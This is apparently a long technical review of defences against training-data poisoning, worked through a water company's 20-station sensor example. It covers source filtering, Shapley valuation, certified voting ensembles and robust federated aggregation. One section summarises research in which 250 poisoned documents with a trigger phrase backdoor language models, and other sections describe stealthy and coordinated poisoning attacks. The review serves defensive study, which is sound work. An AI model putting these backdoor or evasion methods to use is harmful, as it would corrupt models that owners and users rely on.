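| Points per device | Devices compromised | Perfect detection | No defence | Removal by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
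| 10 | 50% | 84.6% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 70% | 76.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| 70 | 50% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 50.0% |

With 50 points per device and 10% of devices compromised, removing data by source did worse than no defence. A false alarm does more harm when groups are large, because here it throws out 50 good points at once.

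The paper states that neither method helps once 50% or more of the devices are compromised, which seems to conflict with the clear gains in this table at 50%. That statement is about an experiment with 100 points per device, and the table covers 10, 50 and 70, so both could be true, but Baracaldo and colleagues don't explain the difference. The averages also look noisy. With 50 points per device, the method reached 83% accuracy when half of the devices were compromised but only 73% when a fifth were.

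These results are a reason to try grouping data by source, but they don't show how well it would work for a modern model. The data sets were tiny, and every compromised device sent only poisoned data, which is the easiest case for a method that accepts or rejects all of a device's data together. The paper's only evidence for the version without a trusted set is the simulation above.

### Sources that work together

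Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources are independent and left collusion to future work. This is a serious gap because if stations 3 and 4 send the same poisoned data, removing station 3 leaves station 4's copy in the training set. Accuracy then hardly changes, and neither station looks harmful.

Trust scores also fail when many sources collude. If 11 of 20 stations report 0.20 milligrams of chlorine and nine report the true 0.50, the mean is 0.335. The false values are closer to the mean and have an agreement score of about 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the honest values.

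The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, can reveal collusion that leaving out one source misses. For source i among k sources, it is

φᵢ = (1/k) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(k − 1, |S|)

where S runs over every possible group of the other sources, v is the accuracy of a model trained on a group, and C(k − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size as S.

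Suppose honest station A alone gives 90% accuracy, A together with B, C or both gives 70%, and any group without A gives 50%, the same as guessing. Leaving B out of the full set changes nothing, because C still keeps accuracy at 70%. But adding B to A alone lowers accuracy by 20 points. The formula gives that case a weight of 1/6, so B's value is −3.3 points, and C's is the same. A's value is +26.7 points.

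The drawback is the cost. With 20 stations there are 2²⁰ groups, so the company would have to train over a million models. Several recent papers reduce this. *Local Shapley* (2026) avoids training again on subsets that several valuations share. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, proved that with many sources the value approaches a simple product:

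(source's size ÷ average size) × signal × (1 + ½ + … + 1/(k − 1)) ÷ k

The signal measures how far the source's data differs from everyone else's in a direction that affects accuracy. For 20 stations of equal size, the product is 0.18 times the signal. The approximation improves slowly and may be rough with only 20 sources. The proof assumes that accuracy varies smoothly with the data and that the surrounding sources are independent draws from one population, so it doesn't cover sources that collude.

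Influence functions take even less computation. They use a trained model's gradients, the directions in which each record pushes the parameters, to estimate how the model would change without that record, which avoids retraining. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averages these estimates over up to five documents per source, but treats the result only as a supplement to retraining. With so few documents checked, a source could also easily hide a small amount of poison. *Traceprop* (2026) adds up influence by source in a single pass. It beat a simpler gradient measure on three data sets that combined several real sources, but didn't help on a fourth, a single survey that the researchers had split into groups. Grouping records seems to be of little use when the groups don't match where the records came from.

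Another way around collusion is to add sources instead of removing them. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested training on part of the trusted set, adding one source, and checking whether accuracy on the rest of the trusted set falls. A colluding source can't mask the harm because its data isn't in the training set. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses a similar comparison to judge training data for language models, training a separate copy of the base model for each source. The water company would need enough trusted readings to train a usable model, which may be far more than 200.

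Attackers can also manipulate the valuation. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, showed that a contributor can often raise its total value by splitting its data among several apparent sources, which they call a shell company attack. They prevent this by valuing each contributor at the sum of its individual records' Shapley values, which don't depend on how others divide their data. Their fast approximation still needs more model evaluations than there are records. The water company can avoid the problem by issuing station keys itself, but a website with free accounts can't. In joint training, one participant can inflate its own measured value without lowering the shared model's accuracy, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026).

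### Honest sources with unusual data

Suppose station 12 is the only one downstream of a mine, and its water has a much higher conductivity. Its readings differ from its neighbours', so its trust score is low. If the trusted set contains no water from below the mine, leaving station 12 out won't reduce measured accuracy and may raise it. The company would then remove its only examples of mine water.

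The first station to meet a plume of contamination reports values that differ from those of other stations, just as a faulty station would. Lim and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that users can safely conclude that a value is wrong if it is quite different from other observations of the same event. Their scheme would raise the score once other stations reported similar values, but this helps only if the plume reaches them.

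*TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a poison filter for data that combines several media, such as images and text, warns that filters may remove legitimate data at different rates from different sources, and that removal does not prove malice. The company should therefore quarantine a flagged station's readings instead of deleting them, and have a laboratory test the water. It should also report how much data the filter removed from each station and each class. The trusted set needs some readings from every kind of water, including rare ones.

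### Poison that stays close to genuine data

Many filters look for records that fit badly, so a careful attacker avoids sending any. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies this in regression models, which predict a number, such as tomorrow's chlorine level, instead of a category. The simulated attacker balances damage against the risk of detection. Each poisoned record does less harm as a result, so the attacker needs more of them.

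They think this is realistic because sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker can take over more of them with little extra effort. If all 20 of the water company's stations run the same firmware, the attacker may take over more than one, and the assumption that sources fail independently looks doubtful.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested several defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. When the attacker put stealth first, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it would have been with no defence. Even against attackers who made no effort to hide, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

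One defence, TRIM, repeatedly keeps the records that fit the model best and retrains on those. In a synthetic example, it started to miss poisoned records at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though the researchers had told it exactly how many there were. At that rate, the poison has probably shifted the model so far that genuine records fit it worse than poisoned ones, so TRIM discards the genuine ones. On the real data, TRIM and two of the other defences usually did well with little poison and worse with a lot.

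The paper's own defence, BayesClean, fits a model that estimates its uncertainty and rejects records that lie too far outside the expected range. Poison that conflicts with the genuine data widens this range, which makes the filter less likely to discard genuine records. BayesClean doesn't need a trusted dataset or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. When more than 20 to 30% of the data was poisoned, it did better than most of the other defences. It did about as well as they did when there was little poison and the attacker didn't hide it. But the attack wasn't designed to defeat BayesClean, so its performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown. Neural networks were also harder to protect than linear models. A defence that used a small trusted dataset also did well on most of the data.

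An owner who filters training data should also train a model without the filter and compare the two on trusted examples. If the model trained on filtered data is worse, the filter is probably discarding good data. Instead of filtering, the owner can use methods that limit the effect of a few false records without finding them.

### Testing which data a finished model learned from

The water company may also want to work out from a model what data it was trained on. A supplier's signed list of training data could be false, or a competitor might have trained on stolen readings. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of test.

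- With a backdoor watermark, the owner plants marked examples in the data before releasing it. A model that learned from them gives a telltale answer when its input contains the owner's trigger.
- A non-poisoning watermark leaves a subtler mark, which changes the model's confidence but not its answers.
- A fingerprint requires no change to the data. The owner checks whether the model is more confident on the records in question than on similar records it can't have seen.

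A backdoor watermark puts a real backdoor in every model trained on the data, including those of legitimate users, so it shouldn't be used for a drinking-water alarm. Fingerprints avoid that problem but often flag models that never used the data. To reduce these false positives, the company could permanently withhold 500 readings from the same stations and months as the released data. If a suspect model's average score for the correct label is 0.94 on both the released and the withheld readings, the test has found no evidence that the model used the data. The company should also run the test on a few models that it knows had no access to the data, to see how often the test wrongly flags them.

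A negative result is also weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues developed a general evasion method and tried it on image classifiers against eleven of these tests. It defeated all eleven, and the resulting models still performed well. They argue that earlier studies created a false sense of security by using attacks that were too weak. For language models, *Winter Soldier* (2025) showed that an owner can plant marks that survive the initial training on large amounts of text. However, an off-the-shelf quality filter rated every marked text as low quality, so a developer could unknowingly remove the marks during routine cleaning.

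## Training so that a few altered records cannot change a prediction

The water company can train its model so that a few false readings, whichever ones they are, do not change a prediction, instead of searching for the false readings. It can then calculate a certified radius for each prediction, which is the largest amount of tampering proven not to change that prediction. The simplest way to do this is to train many models on separate data and combine their predictions by vote.

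### Models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described the standard method.

1. Choose a number of groups, k. Compute a number from each record, divide it by k, and use the remainder to pick the record's group.
2. Train one model on each group. Sort the records first and fix the random seed, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and choose the category with the most votes. Settle ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring the category that comes first in a list.

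The number in step 1 must depend only on the record itself. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each image's pixel values. If the company instead assigned readings to groups in rotation as they arrived, an attacker who deleted the first reading would shift every later one into a different group and could change every model.

With a proper assignment, adding or removing a record changes the contents of only one group, so at most one model and one vote change. An altered record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may be assigned to another.

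### From votes to a certified radius

Suppose the company trains one model per station. For a new reading, 15 of the 20 models vote "clean" and five vote "contaminated". An attacker who controls one station can change at most one vote from "clean" to "contaminated", which cuts the lead from ten votes to eight.

| Stations compromised | "Clean" votes | "Contaminated" votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
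| 0 | 15 | 5 | Clean |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | Clean |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 6 | 9 | 11 | Contaminated |

The prediction survives four compromised stations, or five if ties go to "clean". In general:

certified radius = (winner's votes − rival's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. With more than two categories, the company calculates this for every rival and takes the smallest result. Missing contamination is worse than a false alarm, so "contaminated" should win ties. The radius for a 15 to 5 vote is then 4 if the winner is "clean" and 5 if it is "contaminated".

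The guarantee holds even though the company may be counting votes from poisoned models. If at most four stations are compromised, at least 11 of the 15 "clean" votes come from untouched models, so "clean" would also have won with untampered data. The certificate shows only that tampering didn't change the result, so the water may still be contaminated.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also covers backdoors. This holds only if the attacker needs poisoned training data to make the trigger work. The models vote on the reading with the trigger in it, and four models that have learned the trigger can't overturn a 15 to 5 vote. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who finds a reading that fools models trained on unaltered records.

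### Grouping by record or by station

Levine and Feizi grouped individual records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends their proof to any objects an attacker might poison, as long as each object affects only one group. A station qualifies as such an object if the company has signed records that tie every reading to it.

| | Grouping by record | Grouping by station |
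|---|---|---|
| The certificate counts | Readings added or removed | Stations, however many of their readings change |
| A 15 to 5 vote for "clean" survives | 4 readings added or removed, or 2 altered | 4 stations, with up to 2,000 existing readings |
| Largest possible radius | Half the number of groups, which the company chooses | 9 or 10 of the 20 stations, depending on the tie rule |
| It holds only if | A reading's group depends on that reading alone | Nobody can file readings under another station's name |
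| Each model learns from | A mixture of all stations' water | One station's water |

An attacker who controls station 7 can alter 500 readings. Grouping by station keeps these readings in one group, whereas grouping by record would spread them over all 20 and could corrupt every model. Grouping by station also fits the company's threat model, in which one gateway handles four stations. But an attacker who relabels only one reading at each of six stations still counts as having compromised all six.

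Grouping readings by station can make the individual models inaccurate. The company has only 200 contaminated readings, an average of ten per station, and some stations may have none. If six stations have none, their models will probably always vote "clean", so the vote for "contaminated" can be at most 14 to 6. The extended proof allows for a set of records known to be unaltered, so the company could add its laboratory-checked readings to every station's training data.

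Anything else the models share can break the guarantee. If all 20 start from the same doctored model from the hub, the attacker may control all 20 votes. Levine and Feizi found a subtler case in an earlier program they reused. The program scaled the images with constants computed from the whole data set, even when it trained on a small part of the data, so one record could influence every model. They corrected this by computing the constants separately for each group.

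The company can test for such leaks by changing one reading from station 7, retraining everything, and comparing the hashes of the 20 model files with the old ones. Only the hash of station 7's model should differ. If others differ, either information is leaking between groups or the training isn't repeatable. In both cases the certificate doesn't hold.

### What the votes cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The median radius in the table is the number of added or removed training images at which the predictions for half of the test images were still correct and certified.

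| Data set | Training images | Models (k) | Median radius | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 23.2% | 44.5% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
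| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 35.6% | 55.9% |

The radius can't exceed k/2, so adding models raises that limit. But each model then learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes, which narrows the margin of the vote. The extra models helped on the digits, which are easy, but lowered both accuracy and the radius on the photographs. Even the best result on the photographs covers only nine images added to or removed from the 50,000, or four altered ones. These figures allow the attacker to choose different poison for every test image, which someone who can poison the data only once could not do.

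Training k models takes less than k times as long as training one, because each record is used in only one of them. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 1.5 minutes each on one graphics processor, or about 75 minutes in all. The larger burden comes after training, because every prediction requires running all k models and every field device has to store them.

The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's second version learns general features from all the images without their labels, and each model then uses only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and had a median radius of 392 changed labels. The water company could use this version if it trusts its signed readings but not the contractor who enters the labels.

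### Larger certificates since 2020

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the number of altered records that a prediction is guaranteed to withstand by splitting the data into smaller parts and using each part in several models. One altered record then affects several votes, but each model has more data, and the proof is based on exactly which models share which parts.

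Defences against attackers who can add any record may not have much room for improvement. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean records to predict accurately, a data set of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the learner that needs the least data. The water company may therefore gain more from finding a model that learns from 250 readings instead of 500 than from a better voting scheme.

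Certification against changed labels has clearly improved. Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one false label could switch any model's vote, but many models would need more. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model, then find the fewest changes that would alter the ensemble's result. Suppose each of the 15 "clean" models needs at least three changed labels. With ties going to "contaminated", the attacker has to switch five models, which takes at least 15 changes, so the radius is 14 labels instead of four.

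On CIFAR-10, a vote among only ten models was certified against a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST, the median was 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data did better than any vote. These results are evidence against the earlier practice of using thousands of models, but they depend on strong regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For real ones it is an approximation that improves with width, so I would not rely on 219 as a strict guarantee for an ordinary network.

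### Bounding every model that training could produce

A second approach uses a single model and works out how far tampering could have moved its parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces each parameter with a range containing every value it could have reached, and updates the range at every training step.

Suppose the training program adjusts a parameter by averaging the adjustments computed from 100 readings at a time, and clips each one to between −1 and 1. If five readings are false, each can shift its own adjustment by at most 2, so the average shifts by at most 5 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.1. The program multiplies the average by a small step size, say 0.1, so after one step the parameter is within 0.01 of the value it would have had without the false readings. The next step starts from this range of possible values, which makes even the true readings'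 adjustments uncertain, and the range widens again. After training, a prediction is certified if its category has the highest score for every combination of parameters within the final ranges.

The proof holds for one fixed order of the data, one set of starting parameters and one set of training settings. Unlike voting, this method requires the company to store only one model, and calculating the ranges usually less than doubles the training time. The method can also cover small amounts of noise in many records, which would defeat a vote because every group would contain changed data. In a test on household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues obtained meaningful error bounds even when the attacker could slightly change every record.

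The ranges become too wide because the method assumes the worst for each parameter separately, although no single attack could cause all those worst cases together. For a model with ten parameters, 128 training points and one changed label, the method took two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340, while a near-exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave 15. On MNIST with changed labels, voting certified more in every setting. Sosnin and colleagues say that voting with 3,000 models takes about 20 hours and their own method a few seconds, though Levine and Feizi's timings for voting come to about eight hours.

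The ranges stay narrower when training is short, batches are large and few parameters change, so the method suits an owner who adapts a trusted model to new data. Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network for retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a newly added condition. About 600 of those 3,000 scans had to have false labels before the guaranteed accuracy fell to what the network had achieved without the new data.

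### Finding the worst attack exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removed the looseness by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Mixed-integer programming handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or 0 for whether the attacker altered a given record. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the owner knows the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

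The exact method works only on very small problems. The models had a single linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 records. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove the exact answer within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. The faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in any of these tests, so the exact method is useful for showing how much their guarantees understate the models' robustness. It is far too slow for a neural network trained on the water company's 10,000 readings.

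### Why close calls can't be protected

Learning theory gives limits that apply to any training method. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the training data and the one input to be misclassified, then alters a fraction η of the records. The results depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way.

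Noisy data is much harder to protect. If some model in the family is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to d × η. If no model is perfect, the attacker can add roughly √(d × η) to the best model's error. With d = 10 and 0.1% of the records altered (η = 0.001), these come to 1% and 10%, leaving out constants.

In the noisy case, a method without randomness can fail almost completely. For example, a method might predict the next toss of a fair coin by choosing the side that came up more often in 10,000 recorded tosses. An attacker who knows that the next toss will be heads can change 100 recorded heads to tails. The majority will then be tails, and the prediction wrong, about 98% of the time instead of half the time. A randomized method can predict heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of recorded heads, so 100 changes make little difference. Chornomaz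 and colleagues prove that suitable randomized methods reach the best possible rate, even if the attacker can see the random numbers.

Voting has no randomness once training is set up. This is consistent with its certificates because, on highly ambiguous inputs, the votes split almost evenly and the radius is close to zero. The company should treat predictions on ambiguous readings as unprotected.

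### How 250 documents compare with a certificate

Attacks on large models can need surprisingly few records. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

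The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned existing chat models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In one of those fine-tuning tests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

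Teaching a model behaviours more complex than producing gibberish may take more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive. The attack's failure with 100 documents doesn't show that 100 are safe, because a better attack might succeed with fewer. A certified radius, by contrast, covers every attack up to its size.

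Still, the study shows why a threat model should give numbers of records as well as percentages. Certified radii are also measured in records, so a rough comparison is possible. To certify a prediction against 250 added documents, the winner needs a lead of 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models that agree. If the largest training set in the study were divided among 500 models, each would get 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Voting among this many models therefore looks impractical for language models.

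A small classifier needs less data per voter, so the same dataset can support more voters. If 500 readings are enough to train a useful model, 10,000 readings allow 20 voters and a million allow 2,000. The largest possible radius therefore grows with the data, while the attacker's 250 records stay the same. Grouping by source would help further if all 250 came from one website, since they would then affect only one vote. But Carlini and colleagues found expired domains for sale cheaply, and an attacker who spreads the records over 250 of them could affect 250 votes.

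## Training across many devices when updates can be forged or dropped

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data, which suits data that is private or too large to send. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and the bank WeBank as users of federated learning. Because every device's update goes into the same model, a forged update can affect every prediction. If an attacker blocks an update, the model doesn't learn from that device's data.

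### One round of training

1. The server picks some or all of the devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data, often for a few passes.
3. Each device subtracts the old parameters from its new ones and sends back the difference, which is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, multiplies the average by a step size, and adds the result to the current model.

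If a parameter is 3.0, the average update is 0.8 and the step size is 0.25, the new value is 3.2. Training repeats this over many rounds. When the devices are phones, there may be millions, and the server picks a tiny fraction for each round. If a few dozen organisations are training the model instead, all of them usually take part in every round. The water company's 20 stations are closer to the second case.

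Each station should sign its update and the round number, just as it signs its readings, but a signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the station. A server that collects raw data can score a station by leaving out its readings and retraining. Here the server never receives the readings, so it has to evaluate the updates themselves.

### Averages that resist forged updates

Suppose ten stations each send a change for one parameter. Nine send 1.0, and one controlled by an attacker sends −50. The mean is −4.1, so one station has reversed the direction of training. The median, or middle value, is still 1.0. Giving the stations different fixed weights wouldn't help, because the attacker could send a larger number. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one malicious device.

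Clipping limits the length of each update before the server averages them. An update is a list of thousands or millions of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the limit is 1 and an update has length 10, the server multiplies every number in it by 0.1. A forged update that exceeds the limit still pushes the average in the wrong direction, but less strongly.

Like the median, the trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. It drops a few of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum instead compares whole updates. If f of the n updates may be forged, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several updates with small totals.

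| Rule | Result when nine stations send 1.0 and one forges −50 | Result when eight stations send 0.0 and two honestly send 5.0 | Dishonest stations tolerated, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.1 | 1.0 | None |
| Clipping at 2, then mean | 0.7 | 0.4 | No fixed number, but each can move the mean by up to 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4 (fewer than half) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2 (the number dropped at each end) |
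| Krum with f = 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2 (f can be at most 3, because n must exceed 2f + 2) |

To use the trimmed mean or Krum, the owner has to decide in advance how many stations might be dishonest. The owner should take this number from the threat model. If one gateway could forge the updates of four stations, the trimmed mean has to drop the four highest and four lowest of the 20 values.

Clipping fails more gradually. In *Power to the Clients* (2025), clipping stopped a single malicious device from overriding all the others, but once malicious devices formed a majority, their clipped updates together still outweighed the honest ones.

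### When honest stations disagree

The table's third column shows a case with no attacker. Two stations had a solvent in their water, and their large updates would train the model to recognise it. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discard this information because they cannot distinguish two unusual honest stations from two dishonest ones.

Researchers call data "non-IID" when it differs from device to device. According to the October 2026 survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, these differences can make robust rules reject useful updates from a minority of devices, or accept malicious updates that resemble honest outliers.

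In recent tests, defences also lost accuracy when the mix of data differed between devices. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports experiments on small photographs with three of ten devices malicious. When every device had a similar mix of images, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum kept about 80% accuracy in the worst case. To achieve this, the devices trained for several steps before each update and smoothed their updates over time, and the server first replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours. When the mix was uneven, the longer training and smoothing no longer helped consistently. The paper's own rule did better than the others but also lost accuracy. The newer defence in *FedIDM* (2026) also became less accurate as the data became more uneven.

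The best rule may depend on how uneven the data is. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compared Multi-Krum with the trimmed mean when 15% of devices were compromised. Multi-Krum was stronger when the data was nearly even, and the trimmed mean was stronger when it was very uneven. If attackers can only change labels, the plain mean may be the better choice. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) cites a journal paper whose title makes that claim for uneven data. This is likely because a device trained on false labels sends an update of ordinary size, which does limited harm, while the robust rules also discard honest outliers.

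In FLTrust, one of the defences that Khan and colleagues classify, the server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and gives more weight to updates that resemble its own update. The water company could use its 200 laboratory-checked readings for this if some of them show solvent. FedIDM also compares updates with reference data. In one test, it failed against both attacks when the researchers switched off the step that keeps this data clean.

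### Attackers who stay within the normal range

The median and Krum deal well with crude forgeries, such as random noise. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, also describes attacks designed to get past these rules. One keeps forged values within the normal spread of honest ones. If honest values average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a forged 0.6 looks ordinary, and several such values can pull the median down a little in every round.

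Another attack exploits the fact that most of the rules guarantee only that the result is within some distance of the honest mean. If the honest mean is 0.1 and the result may be off by 0.3, the result could be −0.2, which moves the model the wrong way. In a third attack, malicious devices copy an honest device's update. If four compromised stations copy station 3, its water counts five times, and comparing the updates won't reveal anything abnormal.

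Attackers can also coordinate and adapt during training. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack in which one server adjusts the updates of all the malicious devices as training proceeds. It reports that the attack systematically gets past defences built for attackers who are static or act alone. The paper's countermeasure uses each device's earlier updates to estimate what its current one should be. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that existing defences fail to stop targeted backdoors in some training configurations. Both papers propose their own defences, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

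Published results may also make the older rules look better than they are. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only the MNIST set of handwritten digits, on which training is hard to disrupt. About 40% used simplistic attacks. An owner should therefore test a rule on data divided as it will be in use. The water company should give each simulated station that station's own readings, because shuffling all 10,000 readings and dividing them evenly would make the test too easy.

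### Updates that never arrive

If the attacker forges nothing but blocks the two stations that have seen solvent, the other eight send 0.0, and the mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum all give 0.0. A median can limit the effect of a forged value when enough honest ones arrive, but it can't recover information that is missing from all the remaining updates.

Severi and colleagues published the first study of this attack in 2022. Its effect depends heavily on which devices the attacker drops. In their encrypted test, dropping five well-chosen devices cut accuracy on one category of text from 53% to 6%, while dropping five at random left it at 54%.

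The main results come from longer training on the same 14 categories of text. Fifteen of the 60 devices held examples of the target category. The attacker dropped the updates from five devices and, in the stronger attack, also controlled five that sent poisoned updates. The table gives accuracy on the target category.

| Setting | No attack | Dropping | Dropping, with the defence | Dropping and poisoning | Dropping and poisoning, with the defence and clipping |
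|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted links | 87% | 17% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Encrypted links | 87% | 22% | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Encrypted links, and the server learns only the sum of the updates | 87% | 32% | 96% | 0% | 93% |

The paper's introduction quotes the unencrypted figures, but encryption barely helped.

For this defence, the server needs its own examples of the class it wants to protect. It records how much the model's error on them falls in the rounds in which each device takes part, then picks the most useful devices twice as often. If the water company's server favoured four of the 20 stations, each of the four would have a 10% chance of being picked at every draw instead of 5%, and each of the others would have a 3.75% chance. Accuracy ended up above the original 87% because random selection had given the target class too little training even without an attack.

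Against the combined attack, clipping alone left accuracy at 0%, and picking useful devices more often raised it only to between 3% and 5%, so the owner needs both. Picking useful devices more often also worked less well when few devices held the target class. In a test on handwritten digits with unencrypted links, nine of 100 devices held that class and the attacker dropped six. Accuracy fell from 92% to 25%, and picking useful devices more often restored it to 76%. When the attacker also used poisoning, accuracy reached only 30% with both defences.

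The defence relies on other devices that hold similar data, so it fails if the attacker blocks all of them. It also fails if all 20 stations already take part in every round, because the server can't pick any of them more often. The company could give useful stations more weight instead, but an attacker who took over one of them would also gain influence.

### Later tests of forced dropout

Later experiments measured the harm on other systems but didn't test this defence. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ten Raspberry Pi computers and forced two to eight of them offline during four of the ten rounds. Final accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points when the data was evenly spread and by 15.75 when it was uneven. On seven faster devices, attacked less heavily, the losses were 2.3 and 7.9 points.

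Sabo and colleagues also removed two devices that held large shares of certain classes and about 31% of all the data. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.61 points. They warn that this small drop could hide a much larger one in a single class, which is plausible, but they report only overall accuracy for this test. They also call for repeated trials, so the exact figures need confirmation.

In a separate run with five devices, the server refused a second connection that used a device's stolen key while the real device was online. When the real device was forcibly disconnected, the server logged a routine dropout. About a minute later, it accepted a different machine that held the stolen key and used that machine's updates in two rounds. An attacker who has a station's key and can disconnect the station can therefore forge its updates as well as block them. The water company should check any station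 that reconnects unexpectedly before using its updates. The test network lacked protected management frames, a Wi-Fi setting that blocks this kind of forced disconnection. Owners should turn it on where their devices support it, although it won't stop radio jamming.

Dropped updates also do harm when there is no central server. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), vehicles trained by exchanging updates with each other, and jamming selected vehicles did more damage than jamming random ones. When every link was cut, average accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and the worst vehicle's accuracy fell from 70% to 47%.

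### Noticing that data is missing

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack on one category. In the text test by Severi and colleagues, accuracy on the target category fell by 70 points, but overall accuracy across the 14 categories only fell from 96% to 91%. The drop would be even smaller for the water company, because only 2% of its readings are contaminated. If accuracy on those fell from 90% to zero, overall accuracy would drop by 1.8 points.

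The company should therefore measure accuracy separately for each class every few rounds. With 50 checked examples of a class and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically moves the result by about four points, so a loss of five points would not be obvious, though a loss of 70 would be.

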